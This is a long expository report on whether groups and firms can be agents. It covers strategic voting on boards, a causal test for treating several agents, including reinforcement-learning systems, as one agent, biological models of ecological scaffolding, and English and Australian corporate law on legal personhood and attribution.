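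Moen then compares voting on the reasons with voting directly on the repair. If B and C care most about the outcome, neither procedure leads to a repair. If they care most about the reasons, both do, because in a direct vote they would support the repair to have the reasons they believe in accepted. The procedure therefore makes no difference, and the directors' preferences determine what the board judges. Since the case for an autonomous group agent relied on the procedure mattering, Moen concludes that we should explain boards by looking at their members and drop the group agent.

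Changing the voting rule won't remove the temptation to vote falsely. Moen cites a proof by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that, on connected questions like these, any rule that meets three conditions can reward a false vote, unless one person dictates the result. The rule must accept all rational opinions, always produce complete and consistent judgments, and respond to what members think.

Moen adds that strategic voting can give a group absurd beliefs, as he had argued in an earlier paper. He imagines a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. The party will support cutting emissions only if it accepts this claim, and also accepts that cuts won't harm the economy and that they won't intolerably restrict liberty. Two members oppose the cuts, so they vote against all three claims, and the party denies that emissions cause global warming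 even though every member believes it. Moen argues that this denial would make no sense if we treated the party as an agent looking at the evidence, and that we can understand it only by looking at why the members voted as they did.

The argument is good, and it exposes a gap in List and Pettit's position. They need sincere voters but have no reliable way to get them. They suggest a culture in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen doubts this will work, because members would have to know each other's true opinions, and because a majority that likes the result of a lie is unlikely to disapprove of it.

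But Moen's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. He accepts that strategic voting leaves the group's judgments consistent, and that if members preferred to vote honestly, the group's procedure would control its judgments and we would have to treat the group as an agent. So his case depends on how members actually vote, and he supports it with constructed examples in which they know how the others will vote. Directors also meet regularly. If B votes that the plant is safe, the board's minutes will contain a claim that B thinks is false, which will be awkward if a government grant later makes the repair affordable or somebody gets hurt. This gives B a reason to vote honestly that a member of a one-off committee would not have. How strong that reason is for real directors would have to be tested empirically.

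The party's strange belief is also less peculiar to groups than Moen thinks. A smoker who doesn't want to quit may persuade himself that the danger is exaggerated. We explain his belief by what he wants rather than by the evidence he has seen, but he is still an agent. A person or group whose beliefs were nearly all like this might not be.

A more general reply is that we may have good reason to speak of a group agent even if we need to know about its members. Fabian Corver, in *Explaining collective agency*, defends collective agents but rejects the common idea that an observer can ignore what goes on inside them. If Corver is right, learning that B lied about the plant tells us how the company formed its view, but doesn't show that it had none. Moen would answer that once we know about B's lie, the company's view explains nothing further. That seems right about the vote, but it's less clear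 about what happens afterwards, when engineers who know nothing of B's motives cancel the contractor because the board has decided against the repair. Moen deliberately leaves aside how groups act on their judgments.

Moen has since softened the conclusion a little. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2025), he allows that group agency can be a useful fiction but insists that the real agents are individuals. He still holds the view of blame he argued for in *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2023), that members who control their group's judgments by voting strategically are responsible for what the group does.

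### A test for modelling several agents as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat the group as a black box and ask whether we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is one agent with one goal. They worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a more capable agent, but their definitions apply to any group.

The test uses two causal models. The detailed one contains every member, what each does, and how each member's strategy responds to the strategies of others and to the payoffs. The simple one replaces some or all of the members with a single decision-maker. Two translations link the models. One, written τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and the other, ω, turns changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every permitted change y,

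P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V*) in the simple model after ω(y),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. In other words, you get the same probabilities whether you make the change among the members and then summarise the result, or summarise first and make the matching change to the single decision-maker. The group counts as a collective agent if this decision-maker also responds rationally to some goal, for example by always choosing what best serves it in the circumstances.

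Rationality alone is too easy to satisfy, because anything, even a stone, behaves perfectly rationally if its goal ranks all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add a requirement of non-triviality, which an agent meets only if it changes its policy in some circumstances. Pettit excludes the sunflower for a similar reason, although he requires more flexibility.

Their first example is a common design in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward. An "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high score from the critic, and the critic's only goal is accurate prediction. Suppose one action earns a reward 70% of the time and another 40%. The critic will learn these figures and the actor will pick the better action. If the figures are swapped, the pair will switch to the other action. Jørgensen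 and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step version, that the pair is equivalent to one agent that maximises reward, a goal that neither part has.

Sharing a goal, by contrast, isn't enough. Suppose two partners each get a payoff of 2 if both move to a new office, 1 if both stay, and nothing if they separate. They want the same thing, but if each does only what is best given what the other is doing, they can get stuck in the old office, since neither gains by moving alone. A single agent would move. The partners pass the test only if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

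Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes.

| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error |
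|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (payments make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

With these preferences, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is mathematically guaranteed to make each country behave exactly like one agent, so its good result is unsurprising. The median vote's success is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, treating the country as an agent is worse than not doing so. The simulation is a proof of concept with artificial preferences, and it doesn't settle the dispute with Moen, because none of the three rules gives these citizens a reason to lie. It does show that the same population can be more or less like a single agent depending on how it votes.

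The origin of the voting rule does not affect the test's result, because the definitions refer only to what the members do and how they would respond to changes. A board that follows a premise-based rule gets the same result whether a statute imposed the rule, the founders wrote it or the directors came to follow it without deciding to, as long as the directors behave in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues say that rational, goal-driven behaviour may not be all there is to agency, so someone could still hold that origin matters for another reason, but they would have to give that reason.

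The test is more sensitive to members who never adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy stays fixed however the payoffs and everyone else's strategies change. An office where everyone stamps forms in the prescribed way regardless of the consequences would fail the test. A subsidiary that carries out whatever its parent orders would probably fail too, if the model treats the orders as something the subsidiary observes, because its policy is always to obey even though its actions vary with the orders.

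## Biological models: individuals that depend on outside structure

Formal tests of group agency assess how a group behaves now, regardless of where its rules came from. Some biologists study how groups become individuals in the first place, a change they call an evolutionary transition in individuality. All animals, for example, descend from cells that once lived alone and later formed groups that became organisms. One account of such transitions, ecological scaffolding, begins with groups that get all their structure from their surroundings, much as a new company gets its voting rules from a statute.

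### The puzzle about groups of cells

Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce more or less depending on those traits. Single cells meet these conditions, but the earliest groups of cells may not have. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Ecological scaffolding* gives the example of a mutation that makes cells stick together. The resulting clump grows as its cells divide, but it cannot produce new clumps. Selection for the clumps that reproduce best cannot explain how clumps began to reproduce, because it can begin only once they do.

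In ecological scaffolding, the environment supplies the properties that the group lacks, which solves the puzzle. The institute's example is a pond with reeds. Some bacteria produce a glue and form mats at the surface, where there is oxygen. The mats sink unless attached to something, so each grows around a reed. When a mat collapses under its own weight, cells from another mat may settle on the empty reed. The reeds keep the mats separate, and resettlement works as a kind of reproduction, though the bacteria have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group.

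### The patch model

Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, summarises a model of this process that he built with the mathematician Andrew Black and the microbiologist Paul Rainey in 2020. It runs as follows:

1. A single cell settles on each of 64 patches, which all hold the same amount of food.
2. The cells divide and eat. As food runs short they divide more slowly, and eventually they die faster than they divide.
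3. Occasionally a mutation produces a cell that divides slightly faster or slower than its parent.
4. After a fixed time, something like wind or a tide disperses the cells. The model picks 64 living cells at random, and each founds a new patch with fresh food.

The patches now meet the conditions for selection. They vary because no cell can move between them before dispersal. A patch with more living cells at dispersal founds more new patches, which resemble it because each starts from one of its cells.

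The timing of dispersal determines whether faster or slower growth evolves. The cells started with a growth rate of 1.8, at which a patch's population peaks after about 16.5 units of time (a cell lives for one unit on average). With dispersal at time 10, every patch was still growing and the fastest growers left the most founders. Over 200 rounds, the growth rate rose to the model's maximum of 2. With dispersal at time 30, fast-growing populations had already used up much of their food and shrunk, so the growth rate fell until populations peaked at roughly the time of dispersal. Fast mutants still outgrew their slower neighbours within a patch, but patches full of fast cells sent out few founders.

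A second version adds sterile cells, which eat but can neither divide nor disperse. When they did nothing useful, they disappeared. Black, Bourrat and Rainey then let them help the fertile cells disperse, by making a patch's chance of founding new ones proportional to

fertile cells × (1 + 0.02 × sterile cells),

so that 50 sterile cells would double it. With late dispersal, the share of divisions that produced a sterile cell rose to about 15%. With early dispersal, sterile cells did not pay, at least while the growth rate could not go above 2.

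The result looks like the division between body cells and germ cells in an animal, but the groups have no boundary of their own. If cells could move freely between patches, fast-growing cells would spread everywhere and the groups would disappear.

*Biological arrow of time* (2024) reports an objection from Watson and colleagues that the account has to assume "fortuitous extrinsic conditions". The account does not explain why the food came in patches or why dispersal came at the right time.

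### Taking the scaffold away

Bourrat thinks the groups in the patch model are not yet individuals. To become individuals, they must endogenize the scaffold, which means doing for themselves what the scaffold did for them. He distinguishes three kinds of group. If an observer groups cells arbitrarily, the group's properties are "pseudo-Darwinian". If the environment marks off the group, as in the patch model, its properties are "Darwinian-like". They are fully Darwinian only if mechanisms inside the group produce them and give the group some resilience.

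He gives two reasons for requiring internal mechanisms. The first is that without this requirement, some mere collections would count as individuals. If deer formed herds only because grass grows in patches, and faster herds escaped more predators and left more offspring, the herds would vary, reproduce and inherit traits. But a fast herd would be just a number of fast deer, and few biologists would call it an individual. The second reason is that a group held together only from outside may vanish after a small change in its surroundings.

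To find out whether groups could outlast their scaffold, Bourrat built a new model in which slow-growing cells are also sticky, so they tend to stay on their patch and keep intruders out. Cells can spread singly to a neighbouring patch, or a group containing slow, sticky cells can periodically send out one of them as a founder. The scaffold blocks the first route. He ran each simulation for 30,000 cell generations, with these results:

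| Scaffold | Growth rate at the end (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Never present | Close to 2 in every setting |
| Present throughout | Mostly below 0.3; in some settings the population died out |
| Removed after 1,500 generations | Below 0.5 in some settings; back up towards 2 in others |

Slow growth lasted after the scaffold was gone if groups could send out founders often and each patch could support only a few cells. Under those conditions, a slightly faster mutant used up its patch before its descendants could leave. A much faster mutant would have taken over, but mutation changed the growth rate only in small steps. Bourrat calls the results preliminary, and they depend on his assumption that growing slowly and staying put go together.

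Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, worked out more general conditions for collective life to persist after the scaffold is gone. Without the scaffold, solitary and collective life must both be stable, so that a population in either state tends to stay there. With the scaffold, solitary life must be unstable. The scaffold must also last long enough for the population to get most of the way to collective life, or the population will return to solitary life afterwards.

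In the simulations, perfectly coordinated cells divide when they are alone on a patch and leave when other cells are present. On patches with 100 units of food, both this behaviour and a nearly uncoordinated one are stable, and partial coordination does worse than either. On patches with 20 units, only coordination is stable. A population that spends long enough on small patches stays coordinated after it returns to large ones, while one that returns too early often reverts. Coordination persists in this way only if the cells interact. When they ignore their neighbours, their behaviour follows the size of the patches.

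Doulcier and colleagues also partly answer Watson. They simulated 980 patches, ranging from rich to poor, with movement only between patches of similar richness. Coordination first evolved on the poorer patches, then spread to the rich ones and displaced the ancestral type. So the right conditions only have to occur somewhere, which is much more likely than their occurring everywhere.

These results have two limits that matter for any comparison with firms. Doulcier and colleagues changed the size of the patches but never removed them, so the coordinated cells outlasted a change in their outside structure, not its loss. The groups also usually had only one or two cells at a time, and the effect tended to disappear in large groups.

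### Does an individual have to be self-sufficient?

Biologists use "internalist" and "externalist" for two different disputes, and it is easy to run them together.

One dispute is about whether to explain biological individuals by internal or external causes. In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) imagine a hundred cells packed into a ball. An internalist would explain the shape by how the cells develop, while an externalist might point to a round container that somebody packed them into. Most accounts of how organisms arose are internalist. They start from a change in the cells, such as a mutation that stops daughter cells from separating, and treat the environment as background. In Bourrat and colleagues' account, the environment changes first and the cells adapt to it.

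Bourrat and colleagues regard the internalist and externalist approaches as complementary, partly because the two tend to address different problems. Internalists mostly ask how a group stops some members from living off the others' work, and externalists ask how groups came to reproduce at all. Bourrat and colleagues are externalists only about how individuals begin. They still hold that a transition is complete only if something hinders the cells from returning to solitary life once the scaffold is gone.

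The other dispute is about what an individual is. In *Biological Individuality Is Not Necessarily an Intrinsic Property*, Unwin Holzapfel (2024) argues against the common view that a thing is an individual purely because of its own properties. He starts from the philosopher Ellen Clarke's view that an individual needs both policing mechanisms, which limit selection among its parts, and demarcation mechanisms, which maintain the differences between wholes that selection acts on. In 2013 Clarke suggested that early in a transition these mechanisms might lie in the environment. By 2016 she held that individuality should be intrinsic, since otherwise it would be "hostage to facts" about the environment, population size and luck.

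Unwin Holzapfel thinks she was right the first time. His main evidence is an experiment by Brockhurst, Buckling and Gardner (2007) on bacteria that build a floating mat. Some cells produce the material that holds it up, and others, which biologists call cheats, benefit without contributing. From time to time the researchers threw away 99.9% of the population and moved the rest to fresh liquid. Cooperators did best when the researchers did this at an intermediate frequency. When they did it very often, the mat never became dense enough for cooperation to be beneficial, and when they did it rarely, cheats took over. Each cull left few cells to start the next mat, so there was less variation within it for selection to act on. Cheating was therefore limited by something outside the mat.

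The example is contrived, and biologists disagree about whether such mats are individuals at all, but Unwin Holzapfel's argument requires only that nobody has ruled this out. He shows that an outside mechanism can perform a function that Clarke's definition requires. Where the mechanism is shouldn't matter if we want to know whether selection can act on a group now, but it matters a great deal if we want to predict what will happen to the group when conditions change, and Bourrat's stricter standard is more useful for that.

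### What a firm can take over from the law

These biologists and philosophers write about cells, not companies, so the comparison with firms is this report's own inference. The comparison uses one more distinction from Unwin Holzapfel, between *scaffolded* mechanisms, which belong to the entity but rely on outside support, and *external* mechanisms, which do the work from outside it.

A firm can take over from the law most of the work of supplying its decision rules. A new brewery may begin with the default rules in a statute and later write by-laws about who can call a meeting or sign for a loan. If the legislature then repealed the defaults, the brewery's board would go on meeting as before. A board that had never written by-laws might well go on too, out of habit. However, a director who defies the by-laws may still end up in court.

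By-laws also show that something can be outside a firm's members and still be part of the firm. The brewery's by-laws are external to each director but are part of its decision structure. Bourrat and colleagues make a similar point about the extracellular matrix, the material that an animal's cells produce and live in, which lies outside every cell but is part of the animal.

Internal audit is the closest thing a firm has to a policing mechanism, because it limits what employees can gain at the firm's expense. Criminal law deters theft, but a brewery can also count its barrels, require two signatures on a cheque and dismiss a dishonest purchasing agent. It needs outside help mainly when the agent refuses to return the money.

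Private arbitration depends more heavily on the courts. The brewery and a barley farmer can agree to let an arbitrator settle their disputes, and as long as both want to keep trading, they will probably accept the result. But if the farmer loses and is about to retire, the brewery may need a court to make him pay. In Unwin Holzapfel's terms, arbitration is a scaffolded mechanism.

By-laws cannot keep the firm's property separate from its owners' property. If one of the brewery's owners cannot pay his personal debts, no by-law can stop his creditors from going after the brewery's vats, because they never agreed to the by-laws. The brewery could ask each creditor to sign a waiver, but it would have to do so again whenever any owner borrowed money. The rule that solves this problem, entity shielding, has to come from the law, as does registration as a legal person. These external mechanisms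 do for a firm roughly what demarcation does for an organism.

In general, a firm can take over work that involves people who have agreed to deal with it, but not work that requires binding people who have not. One exception was the East India Company, which had its own army and courts, but it was then doing the work of a state.

By Bourrat's standard, an ordinary firm has endogenized part of its scaffold and probably cannot endogenize the rest. He treats individuality as a matter of degree, so the firm would be an individual to a middling degree. On Unwin Holzapfel's view, the part that stays outside need not count against the firm's individuality. The limit on Doulcier's result also applies here, because a firm that carries on unchanged after a reform of company law has not thereby shown that it could do without company law.

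Watson's objection about luck has less force against firms, because legislators create company law on purpose. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* also considers biological scaffolds that people would build to engineer a transition. But the designers of a deliberate scaffold may also choose what the groups inside it are for, which is a different worry.

### A unit of selection need not be an agent

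The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes a device that encloses bacteria in thousands of droplets surrounded by oil. Mutations change the colour of the droplets. The device marks the dimmer ones for extinction and splits the brightest in two. The droplets therefore vary, reproduce and inherit traits, which makes them units of selection, or things that selection can sort and multiply. But a droplet is not an agent, because it does not represent its surroundings or do anything to stay bright, which is the researchers' goal rather than its own.

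Conversely, an agent need not be a unit of selection. A mule finds water and avoids ditches, but it is almost always sterile. Pettit's bottle-righting robot has no offspring either.

Firms rarely reproduce. A brewery may turn its bottling division into a separate company, but most new companies are founded by people rather than split off from older ones. Selection could still act through differences in which firms survive, especially if their routines persist as inherited traits do. But this would not show that the surviving firms had aims, and firms could be agents even if they were not units of selection.

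Bourrat's test of removing the support and seeing what remains does carry over from biology. It can show whether a firm's way of making decisions has become its own or lasts only as long as somebody outside maintains it. But failing the test matters less for agency than for Bourrat's kind of individuality. If the robot ran on mains power, unplugging it would stop it, but until then it would still find fallen bottles and set them upright.

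## Legal doctrine: what the law supplies to a corporation

A brewery can write its own by-laws, but it needs the law to make it a legal person and to stop its owners' creditors from seizing its vats. We can judge how much it depends on the law by identifying what incorporation gives it that it could not have arranged by contract.

### From Blackstone's five powers to modern company law

The classic English list of what the law supplies to a corporation is in Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). Blackstone explained the need for corporations by imagining a college that was not incorporated. Its members could read and pray together as long as they agreed to, but their rules would bind nobody. If someone gave land to twenty of them, they would need a new conveyance each time one member replaced another. The law avoids this by treating all the members, past, present and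 future, as one person. Blackstone compared this person to the Thames, which is still the same river although its water is always changing.

He held that every corporation of several members has five powers, and a modern English company has some version of each.

| Blackstone's power | What an English company has now |
|---|---|
| Perpetual succession, with new members replacing old ones | The company continues, whoever owns its shares, until its winding up and removal from the register |
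| To sue, be sued, grant and receive in its own name | The same, and its directors can bind it to outsiders who act in good faith, whatever limits its constitution sets |
| To buy and hold land | It can own property of any kind |
| To have a common seal, the only way it can show its consent | A seal is optional, and authorised people can sign instead |
| To make by-laws, valid unless they conflict with the law of the land | Articles of association, which the founders write or take from the statutory model |

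The law also supplied a voting rule. In England any majority could act for the whole corporation, whereas Roman law had required two thirds. Some founders had demanded unanimity, which hindered Henry VIII when he wanted religious corporations to surrender their lands to him. A statute of his reign therefore cancelled any private rule that let a minority block the corporation's head and the majority. So an outsider may choose a group's voting rule to get a particular decision from it.

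The law now routinely gives corporations two further benefits, limited liability and a ready-made structure for making decisions. Under limited liability, shareholders risk only what they have put in or promised to put in. The Companies Act 2006 provides the decision-making structure by requiring at least one shareholder and one director, reserving constitutional matters for the shareholders, and setting out the directors' duties. As Micheler and Chim point out, courts have read the duty of care as requiring directors to set up suitable internal controls, so the law now requires some of the policing that a firm might otherwise have devised for itself.

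The corporation Blackstone described depended on outsiders in all four ways distinguished earlier. It could not begin without the king's consent. Its existence was conditional because it could lose its charter through neglect or abuse. Its one general duty was to pursue the purpose its founder had created it for. Outsiders called visitors, such as a bishop or the founder's heirs, could inspect and correct many corporations. Modern companies have gained independence mainly in their aims and in how seldom outsiders correct them.

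### Entity shielding

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* that, of these benefits, entity shielding is the one people could not practicably arrange for themselves. They called it "affirmative asset partitioning"; the shorter name came later. In a business corporation, entity shielding gives the firm's own creditors first claim on its assets and prevents an owner's personal creditors from forcing the firm to break up.

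To start with the second part, suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each own a third of a debt-free brewery. It is worth 900 as a running business, but only 450 if someone sells the building, vats and stock separately. Anna owes a personal creditor 300 and owns nothing but her share.

| | Anna's creditor gets | Ben and Carl have | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: the creditor forces a break-up | 150 in cash | 150 each in cash | 450 |
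| With the rule: the creditor takes over Anna's share | A share worth 300 | Shares worth 300 each | 900 |

Even the creditor is better off with the rule, at least on paper. He might not find a buyer at 300 for a minority share in a small brewery, but even at a 40 percent discount he would get 180 instead of 150.

Without the rule, Anna's creditor might not want a break-up either, but he could threaten one. Ben and Carl would gladly pay him 300 for Anna's share, though they might struggle to find the cash because a brewery's money is mostly in barley and equipment. If Anna owed him 500, he could demand 500 for a share worth 300. Ben and Carl would still do better to pay, because they would have 400 left between them instead of 300 after a break-up. Hansmann and Kraakman describe such threats and point out that the threats give owners and lenders a reason to monitor every owner's private finances.

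The first part of the rule matters once the firm has debts. Suppose a sole owner's brewery fails and its assets fetch 450. She owes her barley suppliers 300 and a personal lender 300, and has no other property. If all her creditors rank equally, the suppliers and the lender get 225 each. If the suppliers come first, they get 300 and the lender gets 150. Suppliers who know in advance that they will come first can decide whether to give credit by looking at the brewery's finances, without investigating the owner's personal finances.

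To do the same by contract, the owners would have to promise their suppliers that they would get the waivers described earlier from their personal creditors. If Anna, Ben and Carl had ten personal creditors each, they would need thirty waivers. A company with 10,000 such shareholders would need 100,000, and the number would change with every sale of shares.

The suppliers would also have no good way to check that the owners kept their promises. If an owner borrowed without getting a waiver from her lender, the suppliers could sue her, but they could not take anything from the lender, who had agreed to nothing. She would be most tempted to skip the waiver when she was close to bankruptcy and desperate for a loan, which is when the suppliers would need it. With several owners the temptation is stronger, because each one gets the whole benefit of her own loan while the others share the damage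 to the brewery's credit. The owners could not easily rule out a break-up by agreement, because co-owners of property generally have a right to divide it, and the law does not let them give up that right permanently.

Most other benefits of incorporation look replaceable by comparison. Owners could write their own voting rules and require loyalty from their managers by contract. Even limited liability is less essential than its fame suggests. From 1849 to 1931, a shareholder who held 5 percent of a California corporation's shares was liable for 5 percent of the debts it could not pay, yet these businesses were still corporations and had entity shielding.

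*Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) credits Hansmann and Kraakman's theory with "unrivaled supremacy" among scholars of business law. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that a firm is literally a nexus of contracts, but they show that the nexus works well only because the law binds people who signed none of those contracts. The firm's hold on its property therefore depends on more than an agreement among its members.

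Entity shielding helps a firm do something Pettit thinks important, which is to give its word. When the brewery's buyer promises to take a farmer's barley in the autumn, the promise is worth more if it is backed by assets that Anna's creditors cannot reach. Entity shielding does not make the firm an agent, however, since a trust fund has it too.

### Whose acts count as the company's?

Somebody must also have the power to make the promise on the corporation's behalf. Attribution rules determine whose acts and knowledge count as the corporation's. Many of these rules belong to agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others and is unrelated to whether a group is an agent in the philosophical sense.

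Hansmann and Kraakman took agency law for granted and left open whether contracts could replace it. Rauterberg (2020), in *The Essential Roles of Agency Law*, argues that contracts could not replace its central part. When a brewery's purchasing manager signs a contract to buy barley from a farmer, the law makes the brewery a party to the contract and normally leaves the manager out of it. The farmer cannot take the manager's house if the brewery fails to pay, and the manager's creditors cannot take the barley if she goes bankrupt. Like entity shielding, this arrangement affects people who have not agreed to it.

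The best-known judicial account of attribution is Lord Hoffmann's in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a New Zealand appeal to the Privy Council in London. Two senior investment managers at Meridian, an investment management company, used their authority to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company as part of their own scheme to gain control of it. New Zealand law required anyone with 5 percent or more of such a company to disclose the holding as soon as they knew of it. Meridian disclosed nothing, and its board did not know that it owned the shares. The Privy Council had to decide whether Meridian itself knew of the holding.

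Lord Hoffmann began with the rules that make any corporate act possible. A company's constitution might say that a majority vote of the board counts as the company's decision, and company law adds a few similar rules, such as one for unanimous decisions by shareholders. He then turned to the general rules of agency and of employers' liability for what their employees do at work. These rules usually give an answer, but sometimes they don't because a statute seems to require an act or state of mind of the company itself. The court then has to work out whose act or knowledge the statute meant to count as the company's.

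The disclosure law was meant to let the market know quickly who was buying shares. So what mattered was the knowledge of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority, and Meridian knew because its investment manager knew. Otherwise a company could avoid its duty to disclose by having a board that took as little notice as possible. Lord Hoffmann did not think that every employee's state of mind would count for every purpose. A company is not necessarily guilty of manslaughter if its driver kills someone by driving recklessly.

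He also denied that there is any such thing as the company "as such", writing that there are "only the applicable rules". He was interpreting a statute, and the remark is more convincing about the legal entity than as a general rejection of corporate agency. Whether Meridian "knew" in law depended on what the New Zealand legislature wanted from investors. In Pettit's sense, the firm knew if the information reached the people whose decisions it should have affected. That is much less clear, because two managers with a private scheme had reason to keep it from their colleagues. A company can therefore know something in law even when the information hasn't reached the people in the firm who needed it.

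### Laws that look for fault in the organisation

Under Lord Hoffmann's approach to attribution, a court still starts with a person and decides whether that person's acts or state of mind count as the company's. English criminal law has traditionally counted only people senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will", which has made it hard to prosecute companies. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised cheap washing powder and then ran out of the cheap packets because its manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's, so Tesco escaped conviction. The rule tends to favour large companies over small ones because directors of large companies are likely to be further from whatever goes wrong.

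Australia's federal Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, gives prosecutors another way to prove a company's fault. For offences that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, they can show that the company authorised or permitted the crime. One way to do this is to show that its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the breach, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company, or in the part of it where the offence took place.

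A bank's manual might tell staff to check every customer's identity, while its managers give bonuses for the number of accounts opened and never ask about the checks. A prosecutor could point to the bonuses and the managers' silence, even if no director had approved a false account. But prosecutors seem to have rarely used these provisions, so there is little case law on how much proof a court would require.

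The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant developed an approach called "systems intentionality". She argues that a company shows what it intends through the systems it adopts and operates. A system coordinates many people's work towards some result, so a court can infer a purpose from how the system runs, much as it infers a person's purpose from that person's actions. If the system could work only with certain information, the court can infer that the company had that information.

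In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), the High Court of Australia upheld a finding that a college had acted unconscionably. The college paid recruiters to sign up students, who borrowed their fees from the government. It had two safeguards, a telephone call to check on new recruits and a practice of withdrawing inactive students before they owed anything. When the college dropped both, many people were left with debts for courses they never took. The case shows the appeal of looking for a corporation's fault in its systems, because the enrolment system determined what happened to each student, whoever was on duty.

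The approach fits Pettit's conditions better than a search for one guilty executive, since it examines how a firm's standing procedures turn information into action. But a system can produce results that nobody intended. A hospital's booking system may fill the morning clinics and leave the afternoons empty for years because of an old setting, which doesn't show that the hospital wants empty afternoons. The inference that a firm wants a result is much stronger if the firm learns about the result and keeps the system, or changes it to get more of the same result.

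British law has expanded the criminal liability of organisations. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made companies criminally liable for economic crimes that a "senior manager" commits within the scope of their authority, and the term covers managers well below board level. In 2025 the government proposed, in its Crime and Policing Bill, to extend this liability to all offences. The 2023 Act also created an offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation commits this offence if an employee or other associate commits a fraud to benefit the organisation, unless it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. Australia adopted a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024.

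The senior-manager rule only enlarges the set of people whose acts count. The failure-to-prevent offences require a court to examine the firm's procedures, but not to find a corporate aim or belief. Only the culture provisions and Bant's approach concern something like the firm's own state of mind. Even so, a culture that tolerates wrongdoing is not enough for agency, since a neighbourhood can tolerate illegal parking without being an agent that pursues it.

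### Fiction, concession or real entity?

Legal scholars have argued about what a corporation is since at least the nineteenth century. Petrin (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Theory of the Firm*, traces the debate to Germany. Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that a corporation is a fiction because it has rights only through an act of the state. This view is also called the concession theory, to stress the state's grant. Savigny thought that a corporation could have property rights but not a guilty mind. He helped draft a Prussian statute of 1838 that made railway companies strictly liable, which was consistent with his view because strict liability requires no guilty mind.

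Otto von Gierke replied that corporations are real. In his view, when the state gives a group legal personality, it recognises something that already exists and has a will of its own. The group acts through senior officials, whom Gierke called its organs, and it can be guilty of what they do. Junior employees are not organs, so Tesco would probably have escaped liability under Gierke's theory as well. A third view, the aggregate theory, treats a corporation as only the individuals in it.

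The company lawyer Susan Watson defends a modern version of the concession theory, which Micheler and Chim describe and then reply to. She accepts that a company can acquire a reputation and an internal point of view once it is operating, but argues that its legal personality comes only from the incorporation statute, not from the law recognising a group that already acts together. A company exists once its founders have met the statutory requirements, even if it never trades. Because anyone who meets them can have a company, incorporation is now more a right than a concession. For Watson, the core of the company is a fund, a set of rights held apart from any human being, and people affect the company by acting on the fund.

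Stephen Bainbridge, who makes the charge of reification mentioned earlier, objects on other grounds to calling corporations real entities. He thinks people who do so forget that "corporations do not do things, people do". He draws on an essay by Felix Cohen, who mocked a New York court for trying to settle where someone could sue a corporation by asking where the corporation was. Cohen thought the court should have asked practical questions, such as how hard it would be for an injured person to sue in another state.

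Micheler and Chim agree with one critic, Watson, that statutes create companies, and with another, Bainbridge, that only human beings act. They also reject Gierke's comparison of a company to a body, because employees don't carry out directors' decisions the way fingers obey a brain. But they hold that organisations are real in their effects, because routines and shared expectations lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. They argue that company law developed to serve organisations of this kind. Similarly, a chair is shaped for sitting, even though people also stand on chairs to change light bulbs.

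They find signs of this purpose throughout English company law. Two parties can normally end a contract by agreeing to, but shareholders who want to end a company have to wind up its affairs first. Directors owe their duties to the company, not to individual shareholders. If a director wrongs the company, the board normally decides whether to sue, and a shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf needs a court's permission. Such a claim is most likely to succeed when the company cannot decide independently of the people accused. In *Cullen Investments Ltd v Brown* (2015), for example, a court let a shareholder go ahead because the directors accused of wrongdoing were in the majority.

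These rules fit their theory, but some fit Watson's just as well. A fund with creditors also needs to be wound up in an orderly way. Micheler and Chim argue that a company would not have to be liable for torts and crimes if it were only an aggregate of its participants, and Micheler makes the same argument against the nexus-of-contracts model in *How Organizations Shape Corporate Law*. But the law could make a company liable simply so that victims can be paid from the fund. The rules about who decides are harder for Watson to explain. If the law dealt only with a fund, a trustee would be enough, and there would hardly be a need for shareholders' meetings, boards and a procedure for deciding whether to sue. Micheler and Chim also point out that an English company need not have a fund of any size but must have a shareholder and a director. However, one person can be both, so the required organisation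 may be very small.

Watson and her critics are partly discussing different things. She is right about where the corporation comes from, and they have a good case about which organisations shaped the law. Bainbridge's slogan is true, but like Ludwig's point about the treasurer's signature, it does not settle the main question. Equally, having real effects does not make something an agent, since the price of coffee also affects people. Company law gives little direct evidence that firms meet Pettit's conditions.

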